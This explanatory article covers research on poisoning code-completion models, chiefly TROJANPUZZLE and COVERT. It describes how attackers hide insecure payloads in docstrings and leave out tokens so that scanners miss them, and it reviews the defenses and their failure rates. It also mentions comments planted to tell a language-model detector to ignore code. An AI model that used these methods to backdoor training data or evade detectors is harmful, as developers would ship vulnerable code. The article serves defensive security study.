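# Hojjat Aghakhani on Defenses Against Poisoned Code Models and the Security of Training Data

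## How public code can poison a coding assistant

A coding assistant is a program that suggests code while a developer types. Its suggestions come from a language model trained on very large amounts of source code, much of it from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish. An attacker can exploit this openness through data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants, for instance by suggesting code with a security hole.

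*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few planted files could make two code-completion systems of the time recommend insecure settings, such as a weak encryption mode. The files held the insecure code in plain view, so a defender who scanned the training data for known flaws could find and remove them. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could get the same result with files that pass the scan, though the best-hidden version worked about half as often.

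Hojjat Aghakhani, the first author, received a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2023. The dissertation, *Machine Learning and Security in Adversarial Settings*, includes two earlier poisoning attacks, Bullseye Polytope on image classifiers and VenoMave on speech recognition. Aghakhani did part of the work on code models during an internship at Microsoft Research. The paper has ten authors, six of them at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so its positions on defenses are not Aghakhani's alone.

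### From a public repository to a suggestion

Code models are usually trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here a collection of code. Aghakhani and colleagues attacked models from the family that Salesforce researchers released with *CodeGen* (2022). Salesforce trained these models first on general text, then on code in six programming languages, and finally on Python code from GitHub. Aghakhani and colleagues started with the versions from before the Python stage and fine-tuned them themselves, with poisoned files mixed into the training data.

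The attacker in this scenario can only add files to some of the repositories that end up in the fine-tuning set. They do not need to know how the model is built, and they cannot access the training process or change what the developer later types. Getting files into the set may not be hard. Dataset builders often picked repositories by their number of GitHub stars, which some online services sell. Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars put a Python repository among the top 5,000.

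The payload is the code that the attacker wants the model to suggest, and the trigger is the kind of surrounding code that should prompt the suggestion. Because the attacker cannot edit the developer's file, the trigger has to be code that developers write anyway. The attack fully succeeds only if a developer accepts the payload and ships it. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that developers check suggestions only lightly, citing a user study by Perry and colleagues in which participants produced more security vulnerabilities with an assistant than without one. The experiments cover only insecure code, but an attacker could choose another kind of payload. For example, a cloud company might poison a model so that it recommends the company's own libraries over a rival's.

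One of their test cases is the example from here on. Developers using Flask, a Python framework for building websites, often need a function that fills in a page template with data, such as a visitor's name, and sends the page to the browser. They usually call `render_template` for this. According to Flask's *Templates* documentation, this call escapes the data in HTML templates by default, replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser displays as plain text. The attacker's payload is `jinja2.Template().render()`, which calls Flask's underlying template engine directly. This engine leaves escaping off unless the programmer turns it on, according to *Jinja2 templating with autoescape=False*, a help page for GitHub's CodeQL scanning tool. A visitor could then submit a script instead of a name and have it run in other people's browsers,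 where it might steal their login cookies. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. The two calls produce the same page for an ordinary name, so a developer who tries out the suggestion probably wouldn't notice the flaw.

### What each attack leaves in the training data

Aghakhani and colleagues compare three attacks. They differ in how much of the payload a defender could see by looking through the training files.

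Aghakhani and colleagues use the method of Schuster and colleagues as a baseline and call it SIMPLE. Its planted files look like normal web code, except that the payload replaces the safe call. Static analysis, which checks code for known flaws without running it, is good at finding such payloads. A published rule for the scanning tool Semgrep flagged every SIMPLE file in the Flask case.

COVERT moves the poisoned code into docstrings. A docstring is explanatory text inside a Python file that does not run as code, so scanners that look for vulnerabilities normally ignore it. The model still learns from docstrings because it is trained to predict all the text in a file. Aghakhani and colleagues found that a model trained on payloads in docstrings will go on to suggest them in working code. However, the payload still appears verbatim, so a defender who knows the string can search whole files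 for it.

TROJANPUZZLE also uses docstrings, but it leaves out part of the payload. In the Flask case, the planted files replace the word `render` with an unrelated word, so a search for the complete payload finds nothing in them. The rest of the call stays visible, so a better-informed search might catch it.

### Where the missing word comes from

The model gets the missing word from the developer's own file. A Python file that uses `render_template` nearly always imports it by name near the top, so the word `render` is already there when the developer asks for a suggestion. The word varies across the planted files, but in each one the word at that spot in the import line matches the word in the payload's gap. The model can learn from this to copy whatever word is in the import line, rather than to reproduce a particular phrase. Given a real file with `render` in the import line, it copies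 `render` into the gap and produces a complete payload that no planted file contained.

Language models are well suited to this sort of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes small circuits, called induction heads, inside transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B. Because it works from the text at hand, it can do this even for pairs that were absent from the training data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary attention heads (the parts of a transformer that relate one token to another) acquire this behavior in standard training.

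Induction heads may carry out the attack, but this has not been established. Aghakhani and colleagues credit the model's attention mechanism in general terms and did not look inside the poisoned models. Their attack also needs a looser kind of copying than the basic induction pattern, because the text just before the word differs between the import line and the payload. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger networks but still retrieves tokens by matching earlier text. This makes the copying unsurprising but does not identify the circuit responsible.

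The model can copy the missing piece only if the developer's file contains it, which limits the attack. In each of their four trials, Aghakhani and colleagues counted how often relevant real files, meaning those with the kind of code the attack targets, also contained the missing piece.

| Weakness | Safe code | Payload | Relevant files containing the missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | `render_template` | `jinja2.Template().render()` | 1,319 of 1,345 (98.07%) |
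| Path traversal | `send_from_directory` | `send_file` | 77 of 88 (87.5%) |
| Deserialization of untrusted data | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` with the default loader | 792 of 862 (91.88%) |
| SQL injection | Query placeholder without quotation marks | The same placeholder inside quotation marks | 93 of 249 (37.35%) |

Path traversal lets visitors fetch files from outside the folder they are allowed to access. Unsafe deserialization can let a malicious data file run commands on the server, and SQL injection lets visitors insert instructions into a database query. These flaws and cross-site scripting are common and serious. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second, path traversal sixth and deserialization fifteenth.

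In the first three trials, the missing piece is part of a name that developers routinely import, so the restriction hinders the attacker little. In the SQL trial, it is a pair of single quotation marks, and nearly two thirds of the relevant files had none to copy. SIMPLE and COVERT don't have this restriction because their planted files contain the whole payload.

### How often the attacks worked

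For the main experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They did this separately for each attack and each weakness. To test a model, they took 40 real files per weakness that were not used in training, cut each one off just before the safe call, and had the model continue it 50 times.

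They measured attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of the model's first k suggestions contains the payload. They counted only the exact insecure code the attack was meant to produce. They sampled at three levels of randomness and reported the best result for the attacker. This is standard practice, but it slightly raises the figures.

Averaged over the four weaknesses and three epochs (complete passes through the training files), attack@10 was 41.88% for SIMPLE, 41.25% for COVERT and 20.42% for TROJANPUZZLE. Moving the payload into docstrings barely lowered the success rate, while leaving out a piece of it roughly halved the rate. With 50 suggestions per prompt, the rates rose to 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%, and the gap narrowed.

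An attack@10 of 20% means that for one prompt in five, at least one of the ten suggestions contained the payload. A developer who looks only at the first suggestion will see it less often. The poison also doesn't account for all of these cases. Before any fine-tuning, the model already gave the insecure code within ten suggestions for 12.5% of the path traversal prompts and 2.5% of the SQL prompts, and never in the other two trials. The average was 3.75%, well below even the TROJANPUZZLE figure.

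The results behind these averages also varied widely between trials. The Flask trial was the hardest for all three attacks. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of its payload, which occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload. In the path traversal trial, each attack succeeded on more than half of the prompts after the second epoch.

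More training on the same files did not help the attacker. By the third epoch, average attack@10 had fallen to 36.88%, 36.25% and 16.88%, and when the researchers extended the path traversal trial to ten epochs, the rates fell well below their second-epoch levels. They had expected the opposite, because earlier studies found that image classifiers fit poisoned data more closely with more training. Doubling the number of clean files made little difference.

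An attacker can target particular developers. In a variant of the path traversal trial, the researchers tied the payload to a line naming one particular author, like those many programmers put at the top of their files. After one epoch, the three attacks averaged an attack@50 of 80.83% on prompts with that line. After the third, the rates were 75% for SIMPLE, 70% for COVERT and 45% for TROJANPUZZLE. All the test prompts contained the line, so the experiment did not measure how the model behaved for other developers.

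Average attack@10 was somewhat lower against a larger CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters: 35.42% for SIMPLE, 34.58% for COVERT and 18.54% for TROJANPUZZLE. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and in an earlier version of the study, included in Aghakhani's dissertation, the larger model was mostly easier to poison. That version tested the larger model on path traversal alone and relied on an added trigger phrase, which the final paper dropped. News coverage such as Toulas, in *Trojan Puzzle attack trains AI assistants into suggesting malicious code*, describes the version with the phrase. Both models are small and date from 2022, and the CodeGen family went up to 16.1 billion parameters.

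### Whether the poison shows in general quality

A company that fine-tunes a model will normally check that it still works well. One common check is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Aghakhani and colleagues measured it on 10,000 Python files. After one epoch, the model trained on clean files scored 4.21, and the poisoned models scored between 4.15 and 4.23. Poisoning did not consistently raise perplexity in later epochs either. This is unsurprising, since the attack changes the model's behavior only in one narrow situation.

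They also ran HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which a model's code must pass tests. After three epochs, the small poisoned models solved 14.63% of the problems within 50 attempts, against 17.68% for the model trained on clean files, a difference of about five problems. But a company with a poisoned dataset has no model trained on clean data to compare against, and the poisoned models looked normal next to the original model, which solved 14.59%. The poisoned versions of the larger model solved more problems than the clean one, slightly over 34% against 31.71%.

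## Why filters on the training files miss the hidden payload

The most direct defense against poisoning is to find the poisoned files and delete them before training. A filter that searches for the payload can find these files only if they contain the complete payload in a part that the filter reads. The defender must also know what to look for, either an exact string or a rule that describes the flaw.

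SIMPLE meets all of these conditions if someone has written a rule for the flaw. COVERT hides the payload where code scanners don't check, and TROJANPUZZLE also keeps the complete payload out of the files. Neither attack can stop a defender from knowing what to look for, but Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know, and much of their case depends on that assumption.

The table shows what three kinds of check would find. A signature filter searches the text of whole files, including comments and docstrings, for a known suspicious string.

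| Check on the training files | SIMPLE | COVERT | TROJANPUZZLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of the working code for known flaws | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Signature filter for the complete payload | Found | Found | Missed |
| Signature filter for the trigger or the visible part of the payload | Found | Found | Found |

### Scanning the code for flaws

Aghakhani and colleagues measured only one of these nine results, the success of a Semgrep rule against SIMPLE in the Flask case. The other eight are fairly safe inferences from what the files contain and what each check reads. A later test is consistent with them. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried CodeQL on a range of attacks, including COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE, and concluded that existing defenses of this kind remain ineffective.

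The perfect score against SIMPLE overstates how well static analysis works, because the Semgrep rule describes exactly the call that the attack plants. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested Semgrep on a harder task. He replaced safe code with vulnerable code in a collection of short Python samples, hid nothing in comments, and ran a broad set of security rules over the result. With 60 poisoned samples in the collection, Semgrep found 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. With 240, it found 149. On a collection with no poisoned samples, it flagged 91 of 1,200.

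The false alarms are probably the smaller problem, since a company with plenty of code can spare some clean files. The misses matter more, and the average doesn't show how many there would be in a real attack. Improta's poison covered many kinds of flaw, but the attacks considered here use one payload throughout, so a scanner would tend to flag nearly all of the poisoned files or nearly none, depending on whether it has a good rule for that payload. The attacker can choose a payload that scanners are likely to miss.

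Filters could scan docstrings too. COVERT puts the whole program into a docstring, not just the payload, because otherwise the model would learn to suggest the payload only inside docstrings. A defender could therefore extract that text and scan it as code. In the Flask case, the existing Semgrep rule should then flag the COVERT files, but it would still miss the TROJANPUZZLE files because they leave out a word the rule needs for a match. Aghakhani and colleagues call for filters that analyze docstrings and comments, but they did not build or test one.

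### Searching for a known payload

Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who knows the trigger or the payload can find the poisoned files with a simple text search, though against TROJANPUZZLE the defender has to search for the parts that remain visible. In the rest of their discussion, Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the payload.

For well-known security flaws, this assumption is hard to defend. The Semgrep rule that catches SIMPLE already describes the payload, so a defender who has the rule only needs to extend the search to docstrings. Many such rules are public. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, studied how Semgrep detects 247 vulnerabilities. A defender could turn rules like these into a list of dangerous calls and drop every file that contains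 one anywhere.

How many clean files such a list would remove depends on how common each call is in clean code. Besides the seven occurrences of the Flask payload and the 504 of the path traversal payload, Aghakhani and colleagues found 87 of the deserialization payload in their 18,310 repositories. Even if each occurrence were in a separate file, dropping all of them would remove only about 0.1% of the roughly 615,000 files. For the Flask payload, the search would find at most seven clean files alongside the 160 planted in a COVERT attack, and a cluster like that would itself be a sign of poisoning.

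Filtering out some calls would do more harm than these counts reflect. `send_file` is an ordinary Flask function that is safe when the programmer, rather than the visitor, chooses the file. A model that never saw it in training would be worse at suggesting it in code that needs it. Aghakhani and colleagues give no count for the SQL payload, a placeholder inside quotation marks, but the same characters are common in Python code that formats ordinary text, so a plain search for them would discard many harmless files.

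TROJANPUZZLE makes the list less useful, to a degree that depends on what remains visible. In the Flask case, the planted files still contain the call to `jinja2.Template`, which is distinctive enough to search for, although legitimate programs use it too. In the path traversal case, only `_file` remains of the function's name, and many other names share that ending. In the SQL case, removing the quotation marks leaves the placeholder that safe queries use. So the bottom row of the table holds in principle for all four weaknesses, but searching for the visible part looks practical for only some of them.

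Searching for the trigger is no easier, because it would flag every unpoisoned file that makes the safe call, well over a thousand in the Flask case. A model learns the safe call from these files, so deleting them would help the attacker. A defender could limit the search to docstrings, where a complete web function is unusual, but Aghakhani and colleagues do not consider this.

A language model could also check the files without a list. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 detected the payloads of all three attacks. But GPT-4 also raised many false alarms. It flagged all 20 harmless snippets that used Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, and 13 of 20 that decoded harmless text. Gao and colleagues, who tested a wider range of attacks, found detection by language models ineffective. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so a current one might do much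 better.

The assumption that the defender doesn't know what to look for is more reasonable when the payload is not a security flaw. A particular company's library won't be on any public list of code to avoid, and a defender who doesn't suspect that company has no reason to search for its name.

### Removing near-duplicates

A filter can also look for signs of poisoning other than the payload, such as duplicate files. The 160 poisoned files in each experiment came from ten original files, with 16 copies of each. For SIMPLE and COVERT, the copies were identical, so removing duplicates would have cut the 160 files to ten. Aghakhani and colleagues did remove duplicates from their GitHub collection, but before they added the poison. They made the identical copies only to match the number of files that TROJANPUZZLE uses, and they note that a real attacker might do better with more originals.

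TROJANPUZZLE's copies differ in the word that fills the gap, so a filter for exact duplicates would not remove them. A filter for near-duplicates could, and it might hurt this attack most, because the model needs that variation to learn to fill the gap.

Aghakhani and colleagues discuss this defense but do not test it. They argue that an attacker could evade it by adding random comment lines to make the copies less alike. Yan and colleagues make the same argument and add that an attacker could vary the set of poisoned files. This is plausible, but neither group tested whether the evasion works. A few added lines change a long file very little, so the outcome would depend on how similar files must be for the filter to catch them and how many lines an attacker can add before the attack stops working.

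Some evidence suggests that COVERT can work without copies. Gao and colleagues used only 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files for most of the attacks they reproduced, including COVERT, and report that the attacks still manipulated the models effectively. They used 140 for TROJANPUZZLE because it needs several variants of each example. Their attacks relied on an added trigger phrase, which may have made the model's task easier. Removing near-duplicates takes little effort and many developers already do it, but it looks more promising against TROJANPUZZLE than against COVERT.

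### Leaving comments out of the training data

Yan and colleagues raise two objections to the hidden attacks. One is that a developer can leave comments out of the fine-tuning data. COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE plant everything in docstrings, so removing the docstrings removes the poison, even if the defender doesn't know the payload or the trigger. They argue this without testing it, but it is hard to dispute. The one practical problem is that Python treats docstrings as text within the program rather than as comments, so a tool that deletes only comment lines would leave the poison in place.

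What matters, then, is how much a model loses when it trains without this text. Aghakhani and colleagues chose docstrings partly because earlier work had stressed the value of comments to code models. Later studies mostly agree, though the size of the benefit varies:

- *Code Needs Comments* (2024) reports that adding fuller comments to the same training code clearly improved a version of Code Llama, Meta's code model, on HumanEval. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, there was no substantial gain.
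- In *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025), most models found bugs better after fine-tuning on code with comments, but some got worse.
- *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) separates the effect of comments in training from their effect in use. When the test code had no comments, models trained with and without them did about equally well. When the test code had comments, both kinds of model improved, and one trained with comments went from 2.78% to 9.80% of fixes exactly right.

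The bug-fixing result is the most useful for judging the objection. Stripping comments does little harm if developers will use the model on code without comments. But people often write a comment or docstring describing what they want and let the coding assistant fill in the function, and HumanEval presents its problems the same way. A model fine-tuned without comments or docstrings would have to rely on what it learned about them in pre-training. None of these studies measured how well a model suggests code after fine-tuning on stripped files, so it is uncertain how much a coding assistant would lose.

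A developer may not have to strip every docstring. Ordinary docstrings explain a function in a few sentences, sometimes with a short example, so a filter could remove only the unusual ones that hold an entire program. This would keep most of the useful text and still remove the poisoned files as Aghakhani and colleagues built them, although an attacker who knew of the filter would look for a way around it. Neither Aghakhani and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tried such a filter.

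### Scanning what the model suggests

Yan and colleagues also object that hiding the payload in the training data does not hide it in the model's output. To do any harm, the poisoned model has to give the developer the complete insecure code. That code includes the word TROJANPUZZLE leaves out of the payload in the training data, so an ordinary scanner can check it.

Yan and colleagues tested this on poisoned CodeGen models. In the Flask case, with a trigger phrase added to the prompts, the three older attacks produced 14 to 162 insecure suggestions out of 400, depending on the attack and the epoch. Static analysis or GPT-4 detected all of them. The result was the same for two other weaknesses, disabled certificate checks and servers open to every network connection. It was also the same when they repeated the Flask test with the final version of the attacks, which needs no added phrase.

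Yan and colleagues therefore put the real success rate of these attacks at zero. That figure is too strong, because it holds only if someone scans every suggestion and discards those the scanner flags, and many developers do neither. A company that runs a coding assistant could build the scan into the product, which would make their objection much stronger. Even so, these tests cover only one of the four original weaknesses, the Flask case. The SQL payload looks much like a safe query, and a scanner might well miss it. Yan and colleagues also built their own attack to get past scanners that check the training data and the model's output.

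Aghakhani and colleagues considered scanning the developer's finished code but left it out of their review of defenses because a payload need not be a vulnerability. If a cloud company uses poisoning to promote its own libraries, the suggested code may be secure, in which case a scanner for security flaws would not flag it.

This objection is a good reason to add other defenses, but a weak reason to set this one aside. All of the payloads that Aghakhani and his colleagues tested are vulnerabilities, and their paper stresses the harm of insecure code throughout. They did not test the hypothetical case of the cloud company. The same objection applies equally to static analysis of the training data, which they do discuss. Their conclusion is more open to this defense, since it calls for either new ways of training models securely or rigorous testing of suggestions before they reach programmers.

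A company can also test a model before releasing or adopting it. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a tool that needs no access to the training data. The defender picks a class of vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting, and supplies harmless prompts in which that flaw could arise. CodeScan adds one candidate token at a time to the end of these prompts and looks for a code structure that recurs across the model's answers. A language model then checks whether that structure is vulnerable.

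In tests on 117 models, covering four attacks and three vulnerabilities, CodeScan distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with more than 97% accuracy. It assumes the defender knows less, because naming a class of flaw is much easier than guessing the exact payload. It does not help with the cloud company's libraries, since it flags a model only when the recurring code contains a vulnerability.

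## Detecting poison by its effect on the model, and repairing the model

The filters covered so far check text, either the training files or the model's suggestions. A defender can also examine how the model processes training files internally. If poisoned files teach the model something that clean files don't, the model might process them differently, even when their text looks harmless. In principle, the defender could find them this way without knowing the payload or the trigger.

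Aghakhani and colleagues discuss two detectors of this kind, activation clustering and spectral signatures, but did not run either on their own attacks. They cite Schuster and colleagues, who tested both on an earlier attack and found that they flag too many clean files. Aghakhani and colleagues did test fine-pruning, a method for repairing a model that is already poisoned.

### How the two detectors work

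Both detectors use the model's internal representation of a file, a long list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes while processing the file. Files that the model handles in similar ways get similar numbers.

In activation clustering, the defender trains the model on the suspect files, then runs the files through it and records the activity of its last hidden layer. The defender condenses each record to a few numbers (ten in the version Schuster and colleagues used). An algorithm called K-means then sorts the files into two groups. It picks two center points, assigns each file to the nearer one, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The defender deletes the group that seems to be the poison. One weakness is that K-means returns two groups even if there is no poison. When only 0.2% of the files are poisoned,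 the clearest division may well be between two ordinary kinds of code.

The spectral signature method gives each file a score instead. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, set out the procedure. The defender averages the representations of all the files, subtracts this average from each one, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. The outlier score of file j is then

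τⱼ = ((R(xⱼ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xⱼ) is the file's representation, R̄ is the average representation, and v is the direction of greatest variation (the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centered representations). The product with v measures how far the file lies from the average in that direction, and squaring it removes the sign. The defender removes the files with the highest scores, typically 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned files they expect.

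This finds the poison only if the poison causes much of the variation along v. Code varies in many ways, so researchers who adapted the method to code models often use ten or more of the strongest directions instead of one.

### How many clean files they flag

Schuster and colleagues tested both detectors on GPT-2 and Pythia, an older code-completion model that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. The poisoned files used a weak encryption mode or an outdated version of a security protocol. Schuster and colleagues calibrated the detectors with samples of the attacker's own poisoned files, which gave the defender a large advantage because a real defender would rarely have such samples.

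Even so, activation clustering wrongly flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of the clean files, depending on the model and the attack, and missed up to 27% of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 89.8% of the clean files and missed up to 61% of the poisoned ones.

The best result was for spectral signatures on Pythia, with a false positive rate of 17.8% and no misses. A detector with those error rates would remove all the poison from a set like that of Aghakhani and colleagues, which had 160 poisoned files among 80,000, but it would also remove about 14,200 clean files, so only about one in 90 of the deleted files would be poisoned.

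A company with plenty of code might accept that loss, but it could not count on the best case. The results on GPT-2 are more relevant because GPT-2 is a transformer, like CodeGen. In all four GPT-2 tests, spectral signatures flagged poisoned files no more often than clean ones. In one of them, the method flagged 57.0% of the poisoned files and 57.2% of the clean ones, so deleting files at random would have worked as well. Activation clustering did better than chance on GPT-2, but it still flagged at least 41% of the clean files. Losing that much data makes the model worse. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained clean models for one epoch, perplexity rose from 3.69 with 160,000 files to 4.21 with 80,000.

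These results support doubts about the two detectors, but they provide little evidence about COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE, because Schuster and colleagues put their payloads in ordinary code. A file that consists of a whole program inside a docstring is unusual, and a model might represent it unusually, which could make it easier to find.

Two studies from 2025 tested the detectors on newer models. Improta ran both on the collection of short Python samples used for the Semgrep test, with three models smaller than CodeGen. The best spectral-signature result came at the highest poisoning rate, 20%, where the method found a quarter of the poisoned samples and half of the samples it flagged were clean. At 5%, on the same model, it found 28% of the poisoned samples, but about six in seven flagged samples were clean. Activation clustering was erratic even on a collection with no poison, where it flagged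 from 1% to 61% of the samples, depending on the model and the variant of the method. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of their files, far less than the lowest rate in this test.

Le and colleagues are more optimistic about spectral signatures. They argue that earlier studies copied their settings from research on images without checking whether they suit code. They tried 28 combinations of settings against nine attack scenarios, each time retraining the model on the files the defense kept. In most scenarios, they found settings that worked better than the usual ones. In the most striking case, the best settings cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 4.29%. The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when the defender used one to three directions, and 10.8% with ten or more.

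This is encouraging for defense against attacks that use very few files, but the test was easier than the one a defender would face here. The models had to summarize code rather than write it, the attacker marked the poisoned inputs with added or renamed code, and the poisoned model always gave the same false summary. Such uniform poison probably leaves a stronger trace than code that blends in with its surroundings. The defender also removed 10% or 15% of the data every time. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the improved settings halved the success of two attacks and had no effect on a third. Le and colleagues found the best settings by checking which ones stopped the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do.

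### Detectors tested on the hidden attacks

Gao and colleagues filled part of this gap in July 2026 by running four detectors on files from COVERT and TROJANPUZZLE themselves. With 20 poisoned files (140 for TROJANPUZZLE) among 80,000 clean ones, these were the miss rates in the Flask case:

| Detector | SIMPLE | COVERT | TROJANPUZZLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL (static analysis) | 53% | 100% | 100% |
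| Language model reading the files | 77% | 83% | 89% |
| K-means on the model's representations | 73% | 67% | 91% |
| Spectral clustering on the same representations | 91% | 83% | 72% |

The K-means test is close to activation clustering. Spectral clustering groups files by similarity and does not compute an outlier score, so it differs from the spectral signature method despite the similar name. Nobody in these studies has therefore tested spectral signatures on COVERT or TROJANPUZZLE. The language model did much worse than GPT-4 did in the 2024 test by Yan and colleagues, which suggests that this kind of detection depends heavily on the setup.

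Gao and colleagues report only miss rates for these four detectors, not false positive rates. A detector that flagged a third of all files at random would also miss about 67% of the COVERT files, so the figures don't show that K-means beats chance.

Finding only some of the poison can still help. In the same Flask case, another method found about half of the COVERT files, and removing them cut the attack's success rate from 35% to 9%. But an attacker could respond by planting more than 20 files.

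### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

Gao and colleagues' own method, CodeTracer, starts from an insecure suggestion that a user has reported and searches for the training files that caused it, rather than for files that look suspicious.

It works in three steps. First, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the user's code and the bad suggestion, then writes a structured description of the flaw, including its type, its general form, ways of disguising it and the offending snippet. Second, a smaller model that turns code into vectors compares this snippet with every function in the training files, and each file gets the score of its best-matching function. Third, the language model reads the 500 highest-scoring files and decides whether each one contains the same unsafe behavior.

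In the Flask case, CodeTracer missed 1% of the COVERT files and 3% of the TROJANPUZZLE files, and wrongly flagged 26 and 52 of the 80,000 clean files, respectively. After Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files, the attacks' success rates fell from 35% and 17% to zero. The results were about as good for two other weaknesses. When the clean set grew to eight million files, CodeTracer still missed only 2% of the TROJANPUZZLE files. Tracing one suggestion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

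CodeTracer does so much better because the defender can learn the payload from the bad suggestion. The assumption that the defender doesn't know what to look for no longer holds once someone has noticed the attack. But knowing the payload is not quite enough against TROJANPUZZLE. When Gao and colleagues had CodeTracer compare plain text instead of code vectors, it missed 95% of TROJANPUZZLE's files.

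They also tried to defeat their own method. Padding the malicious functions with irrelevant code raised the miss rate only to 5%, and adding comments with instructions for the language model to ignore the surrounding code left it at 2%.

CodeTracer's main drawback is that it can act only after someone notices a bad suggestion. By then, other developers may have accepted the same suggestion and shipped it. The Flask flaw is easy to overlook, so a report might come late or never. Gao and colleagues generated the bad suggestions themselves, so they did not measure this delay. They also assume that reports are honest. Because someone could submit a fabricated report to get legitimate files removed, they recommend that a person review reports.

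CodeTracer is best thought of as a way to clean up after an attack. It needs the original training files, which the company that trained the model should have but its customers usually won't.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A company that wants to repair a poisoned model rather than retrain it first needs to know that the model is poisoned. Aghakhani and colleagues note that most tools for detecting this had been designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, and do not apply directly to models that generate text or code.

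That was a fair objection in 2024, but CodeScan now addresses part of it. Yan and colleagues compared CodeScan with BAIT, a scanner for general language models that looks for the same wording across many answers. BAIT often flagged common coding patterns as attacks. It recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when given the payload's first token. CodeScan does better because it compares structure rather than wording.

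Fine-pruning is a repair method from research on image recognition. It assumes that some neurons serve mainly the attacker's purpose and are therefore mostly inactive on clean data. The defender runs a trusted set of clean files through the model, removes the least active neurons, and then fine-tunes the model on the same files to recover lost quality.

Aghakhani and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they tested this only in the path traversal trial, on the 350-million-parameter model after two epochs of poisoned training. Their trusted set was 10,000 clean Python files that the model had not seen. They removed neurons in order of average activity from a pool of 81,920, with 4,096 in each of the model's 20 layers. Performance on the trusted files dropped noticeably when 4% of the neurons had been removed and again at 8%, so they took the model at each of these two points and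 fine-tuned it for up to ten epochs.

The table gives attack@10 for the 4% version. Its last row comes from the ten-epoch run of the original poisoned training, which involved no repair.

| Treatment | SIMPLE | COVERT | TROJANPUZZLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 80% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Pruning, then 3 epochs on clean files | 70% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Pruning, then 10 epochs on clean files | 55% | 52.5% | 25% |
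| Pruning, then 3 epochs, with 10 poisoned files in the trusted set | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Pruning, then 10 epochs, with 10 poisoned files in the trusted set | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| No repair, poisoned training continued to 10 epochs | 45% | 50% | 17.5% |

Ten epochs of training on a clean trusted set lowered the rates by 25 points for SIMPLE and COVERT and by 30 for TROJANPUZZLE. TROJANPUZZLE's rate fell to 25%, compared with 12.5% before any poisoning, so most of what the poison had added was gone, but SIMPLE and COVERT remained dangerous. The share of HumanEval problems solved within 50 attempts fell by 1.25 points on average, or about two problems. The largest loss was 3.38 points, for the model poisoned with TROJANPUZZLE.

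Aghakhani and colleagues call fine-pruning promising but say it depends on a trusted set that is clean and covers everything the model should be able to do. To see how much cleanliness matters, they put ten poisoned files among the set's 10,000. After three epochs, the attacks worked as well as before the repair. After ten, the rates for SIMPLE and COVERT were 10 and 15 points higher than with a clean set, while the rate for TROJANPUZZLE was unchanged. Ten files are easy to overlook, and the trusted set would have to be checked with the same filters that the hidden attacks evade.

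### Whether pruning is what helps

The last row of the table shows that continuing the poisoned training, with no pruning and no clean set, brought all three rates lower than fine-pruning did. Further training may therefore explain the improvement after fine-pruning, in which case pruning contributed little.

The two experiments have slightly different starting rates. The table's pre-repair rates are inferred from the drops that Aghakhani and colleagues report for fine-pruning. For the longer poisoned training, they report second-epoch rates of 72.5%, 77.5% and 52.5%. Each of the 40 test prompts is worth 2.5 points, so the starting rates differ by at most three prompts. Measured from its own starting rates, the longer training lowered the rates by 27.5, 27.5 and 35 points, slightly more than fine-pruning did.

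The comparison isn't entirely fair to fine-pruning, which achieved nearly the same drop with less than a sixth of the training. Ten epochs on 10,000 files is 100,000 file reads, while eight more epochs on the original set is 640,000. But fine-pruning may have done this well because the files were clean, rather than because of the pruning.

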